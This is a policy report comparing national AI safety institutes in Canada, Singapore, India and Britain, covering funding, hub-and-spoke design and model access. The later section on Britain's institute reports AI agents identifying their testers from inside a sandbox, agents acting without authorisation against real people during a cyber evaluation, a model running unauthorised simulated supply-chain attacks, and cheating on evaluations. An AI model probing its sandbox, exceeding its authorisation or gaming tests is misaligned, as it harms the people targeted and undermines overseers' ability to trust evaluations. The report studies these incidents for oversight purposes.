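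The two Solution Networks are larger and have more practical aims. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes one on AI-generated evidence in the courts and another on models that treat speakers of different dialects unequally. Both teams are to produce open-source tools. Elissa Strome, head of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, said the networks unite researchers "who might not otherwise cross paths" (University of Waterloo, *Computer science professors receive new CIFAR grants to address AI safety*).

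The four alignment projects joined the British-led Alignment Project. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that they also receive computing resources and expert support. In one project, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is using statistical methods for rare events to study failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A model that fails ten times as often would pass the test about 90 per cent of the time, so a regulator could not tell which model was safer.

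These awards total a little over C$4 million, about 15 per cent of CIFAR's agreement, in roughly the first third of its term. That figure excludes any second year of the alignment projects and includes the whole of the dialect network, which Canada's International Development Research Centre co-funds. The remainder may pay for later rounds and running costs, but the programme still started slowly for one built on existing institutions.

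Results are harder to find than awards. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), CIFAR's account of the programme's first year, reports C$2.4 million for 12 projects and more than 55 experts involved. It highlights three pieces of work: CIPHER, a tool to help civil society organisations detect disinformation campaigns; a studio at Mila that works on the risks of companion chatbots; and a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading models. Only CIPHER appears in CIFAR's lists of the 12 projects, whose awards already add up to C$2.4 million. The programme may have contributed to the studio and the model study, but they should not be counted as results of these grants. CIPHER was still in development. It is too early to expect much more, since the first grants had been running for little more than half a year when CIFAR published this account in January 2026.

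### Do small grants add up to an answer?

The main objection to distributed research is that a minister facing a decision cannot do much with two dozen unrelated papers. This objection was soon tested in Canada. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June over worrying conversations but had not told the police. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office.

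None of the 12 projects that CIFAR funded in 2025 dealt with when a company should report a dangerous user. Nobody could reasonably have expected one to, but a hub needs some way to get an answer when such a question comes up. The government turned to the institute, which by April had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, Solomon said in CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute got this access after a meeting where the minister told the company that all options were on the table. A university with a C$100,000 grant probably could not have obtained the same access.

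A portfolio can also miss important questions because nobody applied to study them. Da Mota wanted the Canadian institute to put the most severe global risks first, such as loss of control over advanced AI, but doubted that it would. Early signs supported his doubt. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that CIFAR planned to start its programme with known and emerging risks rather than longer-term threats to human survival. A senior official told The Logic that the government had not yet decided at the launch which risks its institute would test for.

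Supporters of distribution can reasonably reply that the hub should plan from the start to combine the results. It can issue calls on a single theme, ask every spoke to use some of the same tests, and employ a small team to synthesise the findings. Three projects in CIFAR's second round show what this could achieve. One tests whether AI can correct factual misconceptions among English and French speakers. Another follows voters through repeated conversations with a chatbot to see whether their political attitudes change, and a third tests safeguards against biased AI advice in public consultations. All three use experiments and deal with AI's influence on what people believe.

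Suppose each of these teams also ran the same short experiment and measured a shift in opinion of 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. No single team could rule out chance, because its estimate would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Pooling the three results would reduce the standard error to 3/√3, or about 1.7, and put the same 4 points 2.3 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would take seriously. If each team measured something different, the synthesis team could only describe the three studies side by side.

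A shared test does weaken the argument about blind spots, since its faults affect every spoke that uses it. If the experiment measures opinions an hour after a conversation, all three teams will miss an effect that takes a month to appear. The hub can limit this by making the common test a small part of each project and letting the spokes design the rest. Choosing the test and deciding when to stop using it requires expert staff, so the synthesis team costs more than an editor who collects reports.

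Canada has tried the first part of this reply. CIFAR's second round had a sociotechnical theme, but it was broad enough to include both Indigenous data and the certification of AI for professional work. The alignment call was narrower and brought the programme closer to da Mota's priorities. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) describes a quicker response in December 2026, when Solomon announced C$2 million for the institute to research cyber defence, days after the government disclosed an apparent attack on its own systems. There is less evidence of the other two parts. CIFAR's announcements describe separate methods for each project and no common test, and its review of the first year presents the projects individually, without a joint finding.

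The institute's most useful work for policymakers has come from the centre and its foreign partners. With Australia, it led an international research agenda on AI-generated content, published in July 2025. A year later, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, it published its first blog post of findings and good practice, which covered what evaluators should disclose about their tests. Both publications could help researchers produce comparable results. However, they came out after CIFAR had awarded its first grants, and common standards are more useful to a hub if it includes them in the call for proposals.

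Canada's recent spending also suggests that its government wants more than a portfolio. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises C$50 million, as much as the institute's entire original budget, to expand the institute's capacity to track risks, carry out technical research and evaluate models. Some of the money may still go to universities, but tracking and evaluation are the kinds of work for which a government most needs its own staff.

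The largest sum is going to a single outside organisation. In September 2026 Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in safe AI development by Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). That is more than ten times CIFAR's whole agreement. Bengio had received one of the first Catalyst Grants, worth C$100,000, for work intended to lead to a system that monitors AI agents. He was among the world's best-known AI researchers long before that grant, so his case is weak evidence that small early grants lead to large investments. LawZero shows that a government can use talent outside its own laboratories without spreading the money widely. If LawZero's approach fails, the other 23 projects are much too small to make up for it.

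Canada's experience so far supports the claim that a government can get capable researchers working on AI safety without employing them, but it has not shown that their separate projects can answer a question the government has asked.

### Singapore's university-hosted institute

Singapore put a university centre at the hub. In June 2022 two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation, announced S$50 million for a Digital Trust Centre and chose Nanyang Technological University to set it up. The centre's original subjects included privacy protection, data sharing and digital identity. EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* says the centre would work with other local universities and research institutes. IMDA made it the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to the centre's *Digital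 Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

Singapore's experience is a strong argument for using existing institutions. It had spent almost two years building a research centre before it needed a safety institute, so it did not have to find a new host or recruit from scratch. The centre runs the institute in partnership with IMDA, according to Singapore AISI, so the researchers have a regular government partner who can tell them what policymakers need. A Canadian professor with a one-year grant has no comparable relationship unless CIFAR or the ministry arranges one.

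The joint language tests are also the nearest thing in either country to the shared benchmark that supporters recommend. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and other institutes contributed languages they could assess. This division of work makes sense only if everyone follows a similar method, because otherwise a difference between the Farsi and Cantonese results might come from the testers rather than the model. The exercise shows that separate organisations can contribute to one result, but the participants were national institutes that already had a government mandate to do this work, which most university spokes lack.

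It is less clear how far Singapore has spread research among its own institutions. The Digital Trust Centre gives the institute the task of pulling together the country's research ecosystem, but this aim doesn't show what work has been allocated or what results have been combined. A single capable centre could have done the institute's early red-teaming of a frontier model. Singapore therefore provides stronger support for the argument about existing talent than for the argument for many spokes.

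Hosting the institute at a university centre with an older purpose also has a drawback. The Digital Trust Centre also exists to develop Singapore's trust technology industry, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that institutes with such broad remits have to balance safety against innovation and adoption. A centre that helps local companies sell detection tools, for example, may be slow to publish a test in which those tools perform badly.

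## India's AI Safety Institute: the plan and the record

India announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, eight months after Singapore gave that role to an existing university centre. India instead planned a new hub in New Delhi, with a unit working for it inside each partner organisation. By early December 2026 the hub was not yet operating, but the government programme that was supposed to incubate it had funded 13 research projects.

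### The IndiaAI Mission and its safety pillar

The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion. Six of the mission's seven pillars promote the development and use of AI, for example by subsidising computing power, funding Indian models and financing startups. The seventh, Safe and Trusted AI, pays for research projects, tools, guidelines and checklists that developers can use to assess themselves.

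Safe and Trusted AI has by far the smallest allocation, at ₹204.6 million, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Computing capacity has ₹45.6 billion, according to the breakdown in Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). The breakdown has no separate line for the institute.

In one call for proposals under this pillar, IndiaAI limited each grant to ₹10 million for a year. The pillar's whole allocation would pay for about 20 such grants and leave nothing for staff at the hub. The government could add money, but the mission as a whole has had trouble spending its existing budget. According to Financial Express, it spent only ₹192.5 million in the 2024–25 financial year, and the government later cut its budget for the following year from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion.

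Officials consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute before announcing it. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would select its members. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, described the IndiaAI Mission at length and the consultation briefly, but answered neither question (Rajya Sabha, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024).

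Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the institute six weeks later, along with cheaper computing power and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. His ministry, MeitY, described the institute in one paragraph of its press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The institute would do research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. MeitY gave no opening date, staff numbers or budget.

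IndiaAI clarified the institute's remit in May 2025, when its call for partners listed four tasks. The institute would develop Indian tools and benchmarks for reducing AI risks, write guidelines and frameworks for governing AI, train the people who need to use them, and prepare India for the next generation of AI systems. None of these tasks gives it regulatory powers, which partly answers O'Brien's first question.

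### How the hub would assign work to its cells

Under the May 2025 call, an organisation could apply once, alone or with others, and each partner had to set up a dedicated cell. According to TICE News, the head of a cell needed more than ten years' experience in AI. The cell also needed at least three technical staff, one of them stationed at the ministry in New Delhi. Partners could offer to work on safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, training, product development, testing, or the science of measuring AI systems.

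When allocating work, the institute would consider a partner's expertise and the areas it had offered to cover. It would also consider the detailed proposal for each area, the composition of the cell and the institute's own work plan, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities. The work plan is probably the most important of the five, because it is the only one that starts from what the hub needs rather than what a partner has to offer.

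Suppose a university offers to test speech recognition in Marathi, and six months later criminals start using cloned voices to defraud Marathi speakers. The institute could move the university's cell to voice cloning, which would probably go well because the cell would already employ speech specialists. In theory, the institute could also move the cell to cyber-attacks, but the specialists would be of little use there, and the university, which would be sharing the cost, might object. So in practice the hub can reassign work only between partners whose skills overlap, and it would need to recruit partners with this in mind.

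The requirement that each partner station someone in New Delhi could partly make up for a small hub. Twenty partners would bring 20 technical people into the ministry. They would know which colleagues had left and which experiments had failed, and the hub would learn this sooner than from written reports. But they would still work for the partners, and the hub might have to rely on them to judge their own employers' work.

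IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, a separate call for tools to stress-test AI systems, sets out detailed grant terms. These terms do not govern the cells, but they suggest how IndiaAI supervises outside researchers. A grant recipient must report on progress at least every six months and submit audited accounts every year. It may not hand the project to another institution. The ministry can change the terms during the grant, and its top civil servant or the head of IndiaAI has the final decision in any dispute.

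These are strong powers, but IndiaAI would have little information to guide its use of them. Funding lasts one year, so a recipient that reports every six months sends only one report before its final one. Recipients of the British-led Alignment Project report monthly. IndiaAI could ask for more frequent reports, but it would need staff with the time and knowledge to read them.

The terms on publication and ownership are more favourable to researchers. They can publish their findings without IndiaAI's permission if they acknowledge the funding, send a copy and first protect any intellectual property that needs it. The recipient owns that property, and government bodies can get a free licence for non-commercial use. But IndiaAI can take ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty". A university might accept that risk more readily than a startup whose main asset is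 the tool it is building.

Recipients must also find their own computing power, even though the mission's main work is subsidising it for others. Running eight GPUs (the chips used to train and test AI models) for a year at the mission's subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour each would cost about ₹4.6 million, nearly half of the largest grant. Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80 per cent of the mission's GPUs are unused, so giving safety projects some of these might cost the government very little.

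### Which organisations can be spokes

The Indian subsidiary of an American AI developer probably could not have applied to the partner call. It would have been eligible under IndiaAI's own description, which admitted companies under Indian law, but fundsforNGOs reports that applicants also had to be at least 51 per cent owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin and could not be subsidiaries of foreign corporations. That report is probably accurate, because the official guidelines for the stress-testing call set the same two conditions for startups and companies in almost the same words.

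These rules prevent the big foreign developers from hosting a cell through their Indian offices, however many researchers they employ there. They also exclude some companies that Indians founded and run, such as a Bengaluru startup that is 55 per cent owned by foreign venture capital funds. But a company owned by American citizens of Indian descent could meet the shareholding test. A foreign developer could apparently own up to 49 per cent of a spoke, provided that the spoke did not count as its subsidiary.

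One argument for the exclusion is that a developer should not help run an institute that may test its models. But eligibility depends on who owns a company, not on what it sells. An Indian company that builds language models could host a cell, and the hub would then have to keep that cell away from tests of the company's own products and those of its competitors. A conflict-of-interest rule that applied to Indian and foreign companies alike would address this problem more directly.

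A foreign developer can still contribute without becoming a spoke. Under the stress-testing terms, Indian researchers may collaborate with a foreign person, university or company if IndiaAI approves in advance. A developer could also make an agreement with the hub. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in December 2026 it looked forward to working closely with the institute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to set up applied frontier AI lab in India*. Because of the ownership rules, a spoke that wants to examine an unreleased foreign model will probably need the hub to negotiate access, whereas in the American consortium the developer may be a fellow member.

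### Thirteen projects

MeitY presented eight research projects alongside the institute in January 2025, but IndiaAI had chosen them by 20 December 2024, when Prasada listed them in his answer to parliament. IndiaAI announced five more, from its second call, in October 2025. These 13 projects are good evidence of what IndiaAI funds, but not of how well the institute directs research, because the institute did not commission them.

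In the second call, IndiaAI accepted about one proposal in 80, which suggests that India has far more willing researchers than the pillar can pay for. The process was also slow, taking 43 weeks from launch to announcement, about three times as long as the Alignment Project allowed for reaching a funding decision. Applications closed on 9 February 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2024), and the winners were announced eight months later, on 7 October.

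The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur leads a project on machine unlearning, which aims to remove chosen information from an open-source generative model while doing as little damage as possible to its other abilities. This would be useful if, for example, a developer found that its model had memorised patients' medical records and could not afford to train a new one. The researchers have to show both that the information has gone and that the rest of the model still works. It is hard to show that the information has gone because a model that no longer answers a direct question may still answer the same question in different words.

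Civic Data Labs is developing ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for involving citizens in designing and auditing systems that make decisions about people. If a state used such a system to decide who receives a pension, rejected applicants could help auditors work out which errors to look for. They might know, for instance, that the records often misspell names from a particular community. A technical audit that treated the records as correct would miss this.

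AI Vishleshak, a project from the second call, pairs IIT Mandi with Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a tool for detecting audio-visual deepfakes and forged handwritten signatures. The tool is meant to explain its conclusions, resist attempts to fool it and work on kinds of material it was not trained on. The forensic service can supply examples of what investigators receive, such as videos that have been compressed and forwarded many times. It is also a likely user of the finished tool, which makes this one of the more promising partnerships.

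In the fourth project, IIIT Delhi is working with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, on a certificate of fairness for AI systems. MeitY describes three steps: assess the risk of bias, choose the measures and test the system against them. The choice of measures could easily decide the result. Suppose a lending model approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, and the same share of approved borrowers in each group repays. The model fails a test that requires equal approval rates but passes one that requires equal repayment rates. The certificate would need to specify which measure applies to which use, and this is partly a political decision.

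The government's announcements describe the projects' aims rather than their results. In a Mint article on the first year of India's AI governance guidelines (*AI governance*, 2026), an associate fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank, counted the 13 projects as progress but wrote that their effectiveness "remains to be assessed".

Universities or technical institutes take part in 11 of the 13 projects. Three of the five projects from the second call detect deepfakes, and four of the 13 are mainly about bias or fairness. One of the first eight is closer to an application of AI than to research on its risks. In that project, a defence institute and a company are building models that analyse people's behaviour in crowds for security, though the project also aims to protect privacy and make the models' conclusions understandable.

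None of the descriptions mentions testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon or might evade human control. The omission is partly a reasonable choice, since deepfakes and biased medical software are already harming people. But preparing India for next-generation systems is one of the institute's four tasks, and so far it has the least to build on for that task.

### From announcement to December 2026

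The main public steps since the announcement are as follows.

- 30 January 2025: Vaishnaw announces the institute.
- 9 May 2025: IndiaAI opens its call for partners, with a deadline of 9 June that it later extends to 9 July.
- 7 October 2025: the government names the five projects from the second call.
- March 2026: New India Samachar, the government magazine, describes the institute as "working" to build safety and trust.
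- May 2026: IndiaAI advertises for a director, with applications due by 2 June.
- 7 October 2026: Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, says the mission intends to add to its 13 projects after the institute's formal constitution, as reported by Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*.
- Late November 2026: a safety institute is "also being considered", according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, which draws on unnamed officials.
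- 3 December 2026: Anthropic says it hopes to work with the institute "once it is operational", in Business Standard's words.

Some of these statements seem to contradict each other. The magazine article in March could be taken to mean that the institute was open, and the NDTV report in November that the government had yet to decide on one. Most likely, the institute existed as a name and a set of activities within IndiaAI, but not as an organisation with its own structure. This would fit Shrivastava's remark about its formal constitution and would also explain how IndiaAI could fund projects and invite partners on behalf of an institute that was not operating.

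The autumn reports do not name a director or any partner chosen through the 2025 call, and they give no budget for the institute. They appeared more than a year after applications closed. A university that had lined up four people for a cell in July 2025 is unlikely to have kept them available that long, so IndiaAI may have to ask applicants to confirm or revise their offers before it allocates any work.

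The director's job description suggests that the government had left basic questions open. The duties listed in IndiaAI's *Director* include finalising the institute's scope of work and setting up partnerships to put the hub-and-spoke model into operation. IndiaAI had invited organisations to apply as partners about a year before it sought a director to decide what they should work on. Hiring the director first would have let that person choose the partners and write a more specific call for applications.

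The director would also recruit researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and oversee evaluations and red-teaming of AI models. India's hub could therefore have some capacity to test models itself as well as coordinate. The post is on a fixed contract, and the director would have to refer risks and delays to a "competent authority" for action. Someone with a strong research record might want to know how much freedom the director would have before applying.

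The government's timetable for regulation has also slipped. In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, according to Business Standard. On 25 November S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government's papers were in their final stages and would come out shortly (Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*). On 3 December Anthropic was still welcoming the plan to publish a consultation paper.

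The paper's proposals could change the institute's job considerably. Officials told NDTV that they were working on standards for testing AI systems and rules on who is liable for harm. The government was also weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*. If developers had to pass a test before releasing a model in India, someone would have to design the test and check the results, probably on a tight schedule. The institute might do this, but Vaishnaw has said that industry will have to do most of the regulating. That could mean that developers test their own models and the institute only sets the method.

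### The institute and the government's other AI bodies

In April 2026, while the institute still had no director, the ministry created two advisory bodies, following the governance guidelines it had released the previous November.

The AI Governance and Economic Group coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators. Vaishnaw chairs it, and its ten members include the government's principal scientific adviser, its chief economic adviser and the heads of several departments. Business Standard reports that the group is expected to steer most public AI funding towards a few uses that can produce measurable results within 12 to 18 months, probably in healthcare, agriculture and education. If the group applies the same test to safety research, a deepfake detector will look like a better investment than a long study of how to measure dangerous capabilities.

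The Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises this group. Krishnan chairs the committee, and its other members are two academics and representatives of three industry bodies. One of the academics, B. Ravindran, is from IIT Madras, which is also a partner in one of the deepfake projects. The committee briefs ministers on AI governance, assesses new capabilities and looks for risks and gaps in regulation (Business Standard).

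In July 2026 the committee proposed a third body, a capability watch centre, to monitor developments in frontier AI and identify experts who assess advanced risks. Officials expected to set it up within six to 12 months.

A Press Information Bureau document lists the group, the committee and the safety institute as new institutions. They could divide the work sensibly. If a developer released a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, the watch centre could notice it, the institute could ask a cell to test it on software that Indian banks use, and the committee could explain the results to the ministers in the group. Of the four bodies, only the institute would produce new evidence.

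The job descriptions divide the work less clearly. The institute's director is supposed to monitor emerging risks around the world and issue advice, which is close to what the committee already does and what the watch centre would do. IndiaAI's advertisement for the director mentions neither the group nor the committee, so it is unclear whether either could give the institute an urgent task or would have to ask IndiaAI first. This hardly matters while no institute is operating, but it would matter a great deal to a cell that received requests from both the director and the committee in the same week.

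Existing agencies, most notably the government's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, have also begun to do some of the institute's work. In July 2026 CERT-In opened a "war room" to test AI models that, according to Krishnan, have 60 to 70 per cent of the capability of the leading frontier models. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*, reports that staff look for weaknesses in isolated test environments and treat the work as practice for testing stronger models. CERT-In and several other agencies had earlier had access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, but lost it when the United States limited foreigners' access.

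In November, CERT-In followed this with guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems, according to Mint. The health ministry has launched a platform for evaluating medical AI, and the central bank has drafted rules on the risks of financial models. India may therefore be moving towards a federation of existing bodies without having decided to create one. When the institute opens, it will have to persuade agencies with their own staff and legal duties to share test methods and results. The grant terms it can impose on a university will not help it persuade these agencies.

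### The argument over Indian benchmarks

At the conference where Shrivastava spoke in October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher and senior professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a more basic gap, saying that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". Ayush reports that Vatsa also said none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India. His institution leads two of the 13 projects in the government's programme.

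Foreign benchmarks can miss problems that matter in India. Many people there mix Hindi and English in one sentence or write Hindi in Latin letters. A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison when asked in English but comply when asked in one of these ways, and an English benchmark would not detect this. Translating the questions would help, but the translated benchmark would still not cover caste-based insults, for example, if the original did not.

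Some work counts against Vatsa's claim, or soon could. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, mentions that benchmarks designed for India are under way. In one project from the second call, Digital Futures Lab and Karya are building a public benchmark for gender bias in language models that advise farmers. The health ministry's evaluation platform, launched in February 2026, may be another counterexample, though a test of a medical model's accuracy is not necessarily a safety benchmark. A test of whether the model misses more heart attacks in women than in men would more clearly be one. Vatsa's claim is therefore easier to defend if "safety" means dangerous capabilities than if it includes bias and reliability.

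IndiaAI's funding rules may discourage some of the work he wants. The stress-testing call excludes one-off benchmarks that others cannot reuse and academic proposals that do not lead to a usable tool. This should prevent researchers from publishing datasets that nobody uses. But a new benchmark often starts as a one-off, and its developers may not know whether it is worth reusing until other people have tried it.

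A benchmark also needs maintenance for as long as people use it. A team with a one-year grant cannot promise that, but a cell with permanent staff could if the institute assigned it the work.

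## The case for a strong government laboratory

A safety benchmark for Indian languages would be of little use to the government unless someone could run it on each new model and judge the results. As Rudra Chaudhuri wrote in the Hindustan Times in autumn 2026, "a benchmark is only as useful as the institution able to test against it". Supporters of a government laboratory go further and believe that a government cannot judge what companies or contractors tell it about models unless it can test them itself. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", in a report that The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

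Suppose a contractor tells a ministry that a new model completed only 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The ministry needs to know how much computing power the contractor let the model use, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a higher limit changes the measured capability. Cheating can also make high scores misleading, and in July 2026 AISI reported on its blog that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An official who has run such tests would know to ask about both problems, but one who has only read about the tests might not.

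This is a good reason to have some testers in government, but it does not require a large laboratory. A hub with half a dozen good engineers could repeat a spoke's most important results and spot the weak ones. Secrecy and access to unreleased models are the stronger reasons for a large laboratory.

### Chaudhuri's argument for India

Chaudhuri gave four reasons India needs a working institute soon. No Indian body exists solely to test models for Indian users, so officials and executives cannot check whether a model is safe for them or works in their languages. The armed forces are considering AI for tasks from payroll to targeting, and he thinks the company that sold a system should not be the only one to vet it. Several international bodies are writing standards, and India will have little influence over them without evidence of its own. If India moves quickly, it could also become the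 first trusted country in the Global South to set benchmarks that matter to developing countries.

The best argument for a central laboratory is military, since an army is unlikely to send a targeting system to a dozen universities. Testing in Indian languages is a weaker argument, because universities and companies across India already have people who speak them, and they can test public models without permission.

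Chaudhuri describes the government's hub-and-spoke plan, which would link the ministry with companies and research institutions, without criticising it. His complaint is that the institute is not yet working, and he objects to treating it as "one more administrative unit tucked inside a ministry". He compares its importance to that of the Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1948, and the Indian Space Research Organisation, founded in 1969. Exceptional scientists shaped both, and he wants a leader of the same calibre for the safety institute.

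A famous scientist could be as useful to a hub as to a laboratory, because a hub has to persuade universities to change their plans. But such a scientist would probably want colleagues and equipment close by. The comparison with India's space programme is also limited, because India could build rockets without a foreign company's permission, whereas a safety institute spends much of its time testing other people's products.

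Britain divided the leadership of its AI Security Institute among several people. According to the institute's *About* page, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister, and its chair is a technology investor. India advertised for a single director to run everything from recruitment to testing. If the government cannot find one person with both the scientific standing and the patience for administration, it could split the job between two people.

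### Why access favours the centre

A developer that shares an unreleased model gives up some control over one of its most valuable secrets, so it will probably prefer a single agreement with a single laboratory, whose staff it can get to know. Suppose every organisation that handles the model has a 2 per cent chance each year of leaking something important. If leaks are independent, a hub and 12 spokes with the same access would have about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹³) of at least one leak a year, compared with 2 per cent for a single laboratory. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because a laboratory with 100 people has more ways to leak than a university team of four. But after a leak from the hub-and-spoke network, the developer would have 13 organisations to investigate instead of one, and it might withdraw access from all of them.

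A government laboratory can also employ people with security clearance, who may see intelligence about real attackers. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in early 2026, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A tester who knows which techniques hostile groups are struggling with can check whether a model would help with them. A university could not easily get this information, and a researcher who did get it could not publish the resulting test.

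The findings can themselves be dangerous. New York Times reporters watched AISI's red team use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Until the developer fixes such a weakness, anyone who has the successful prompts can use them to get the same answer. A hub that circulated them to 12 spokes for comparison would create 12 more places from which they could leak. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, though it publishes many of its tools, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

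Secrecy makes the laboratory itself harder to check. Outside scientists cannot repeat unpublished tests, and even Parliament has struggled to get the institute's attention. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter that its July request for a meeting was not confirmed until September.

### What a university would need

A university that wanted to test an unreleased model's ability to attack computer networks would first need the developer's permission, and the two would have to agree on who may use the model, what they may publish and who pays if something leaks. A university that does one project a year would spend much of that project on this legal work. A government laboratory negotiates the terms once with each developer and can reuse them for the next model.

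It would then have to agree on the depth of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and governments all use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between. Even a black-box tester may need a version with some safeguards switched off, because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do. Access that is more useful to testers could also do more damage if it leaked.

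RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Anthropic's newest models. Under such a ban, a university research group with doctoral students from six countries might have to keep most of them off projects that use those models. Government laboratories often have to select staff by nationality, which universities can seldom do with students.

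Secure computing is harder still. The model must be able to attack realistic targets without reaching real ones, and AISI's record suggests that this is difficult. In April 2026 it described an experiment in which an AI agent inside a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who its human operator was, despite countermeasures. Then, during a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that AISI changed its evaluation procedures in response. In October the institute said it still had security work to do. This counts against AISI's competence, but it is also a reason to be wary of asking 12 universities to each build such an environment.

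The university would also need a large budget for each test and a team that could start immediately. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). That April, AISI had published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. A professor whose researchers were teaching or finishing other papers could not respond that quickly, so the hub would have to pay people to be available between releases.

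Finally, the university would need someone to report dangerous findings to. If its team discovered that a model could disable hospital computers, it would have to warn the developer and the national cyber security agency before telling anyone else. As a result, a doctoral student on the team might have to wait a year to publish the work, or never be able to.

Some universities could meet all these conditions with enough money. It is cheaper to have their researchers work in the laboratory, on its machines and under its agreements. India's plan already requires each partner to station one technical person in New Delhi. If the hub had a secure testing room, those people could do confidential work there while their colleagues at the university developed methods on public models. The hub would still need enough engineers of its own to run the room safely.

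### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is the best example of a laboratory that can do this work. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The government added £120 million in its October 2026 budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The American institute will receive about $10 million this year.

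OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have agreements with AISI and have shared frontier models with it before release, according to Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the American think tank CEPA. Microsoft's May 2026 agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI. Besides prompting finished models, AISI's researchers have attacked the monitoring systems that developers use internally to watch their own models. But developers do not tell AISI how they train their leading models, so it may find a fault without being able to establish its cause.

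The table gives some of the results AISI published in 2026. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on.

| Published | What AISI tested | Result | Special access needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Significant improvement on simulated cyber-attacks with many steps | Yes |
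| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish | Yes, before release |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight | Cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier | No |
| July | Kimi K3 | Behind the leading American closed models on cyber skills | No |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | More unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models | Yes, before release |
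| October | Open-weight models for biology | Filtering dangerous training data worked as a safeguard, but further training might undo it | No |

AISI needed special access for the tests that could affect a release. A university with enough computing power could have done the other three. Open-weight models are also a growing part of the problem. AISI found that they trailed closed models in cyber skills by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that the gap had since shrunk. The argument from access therefore applies to much of a safety institute's work, but not all of it.

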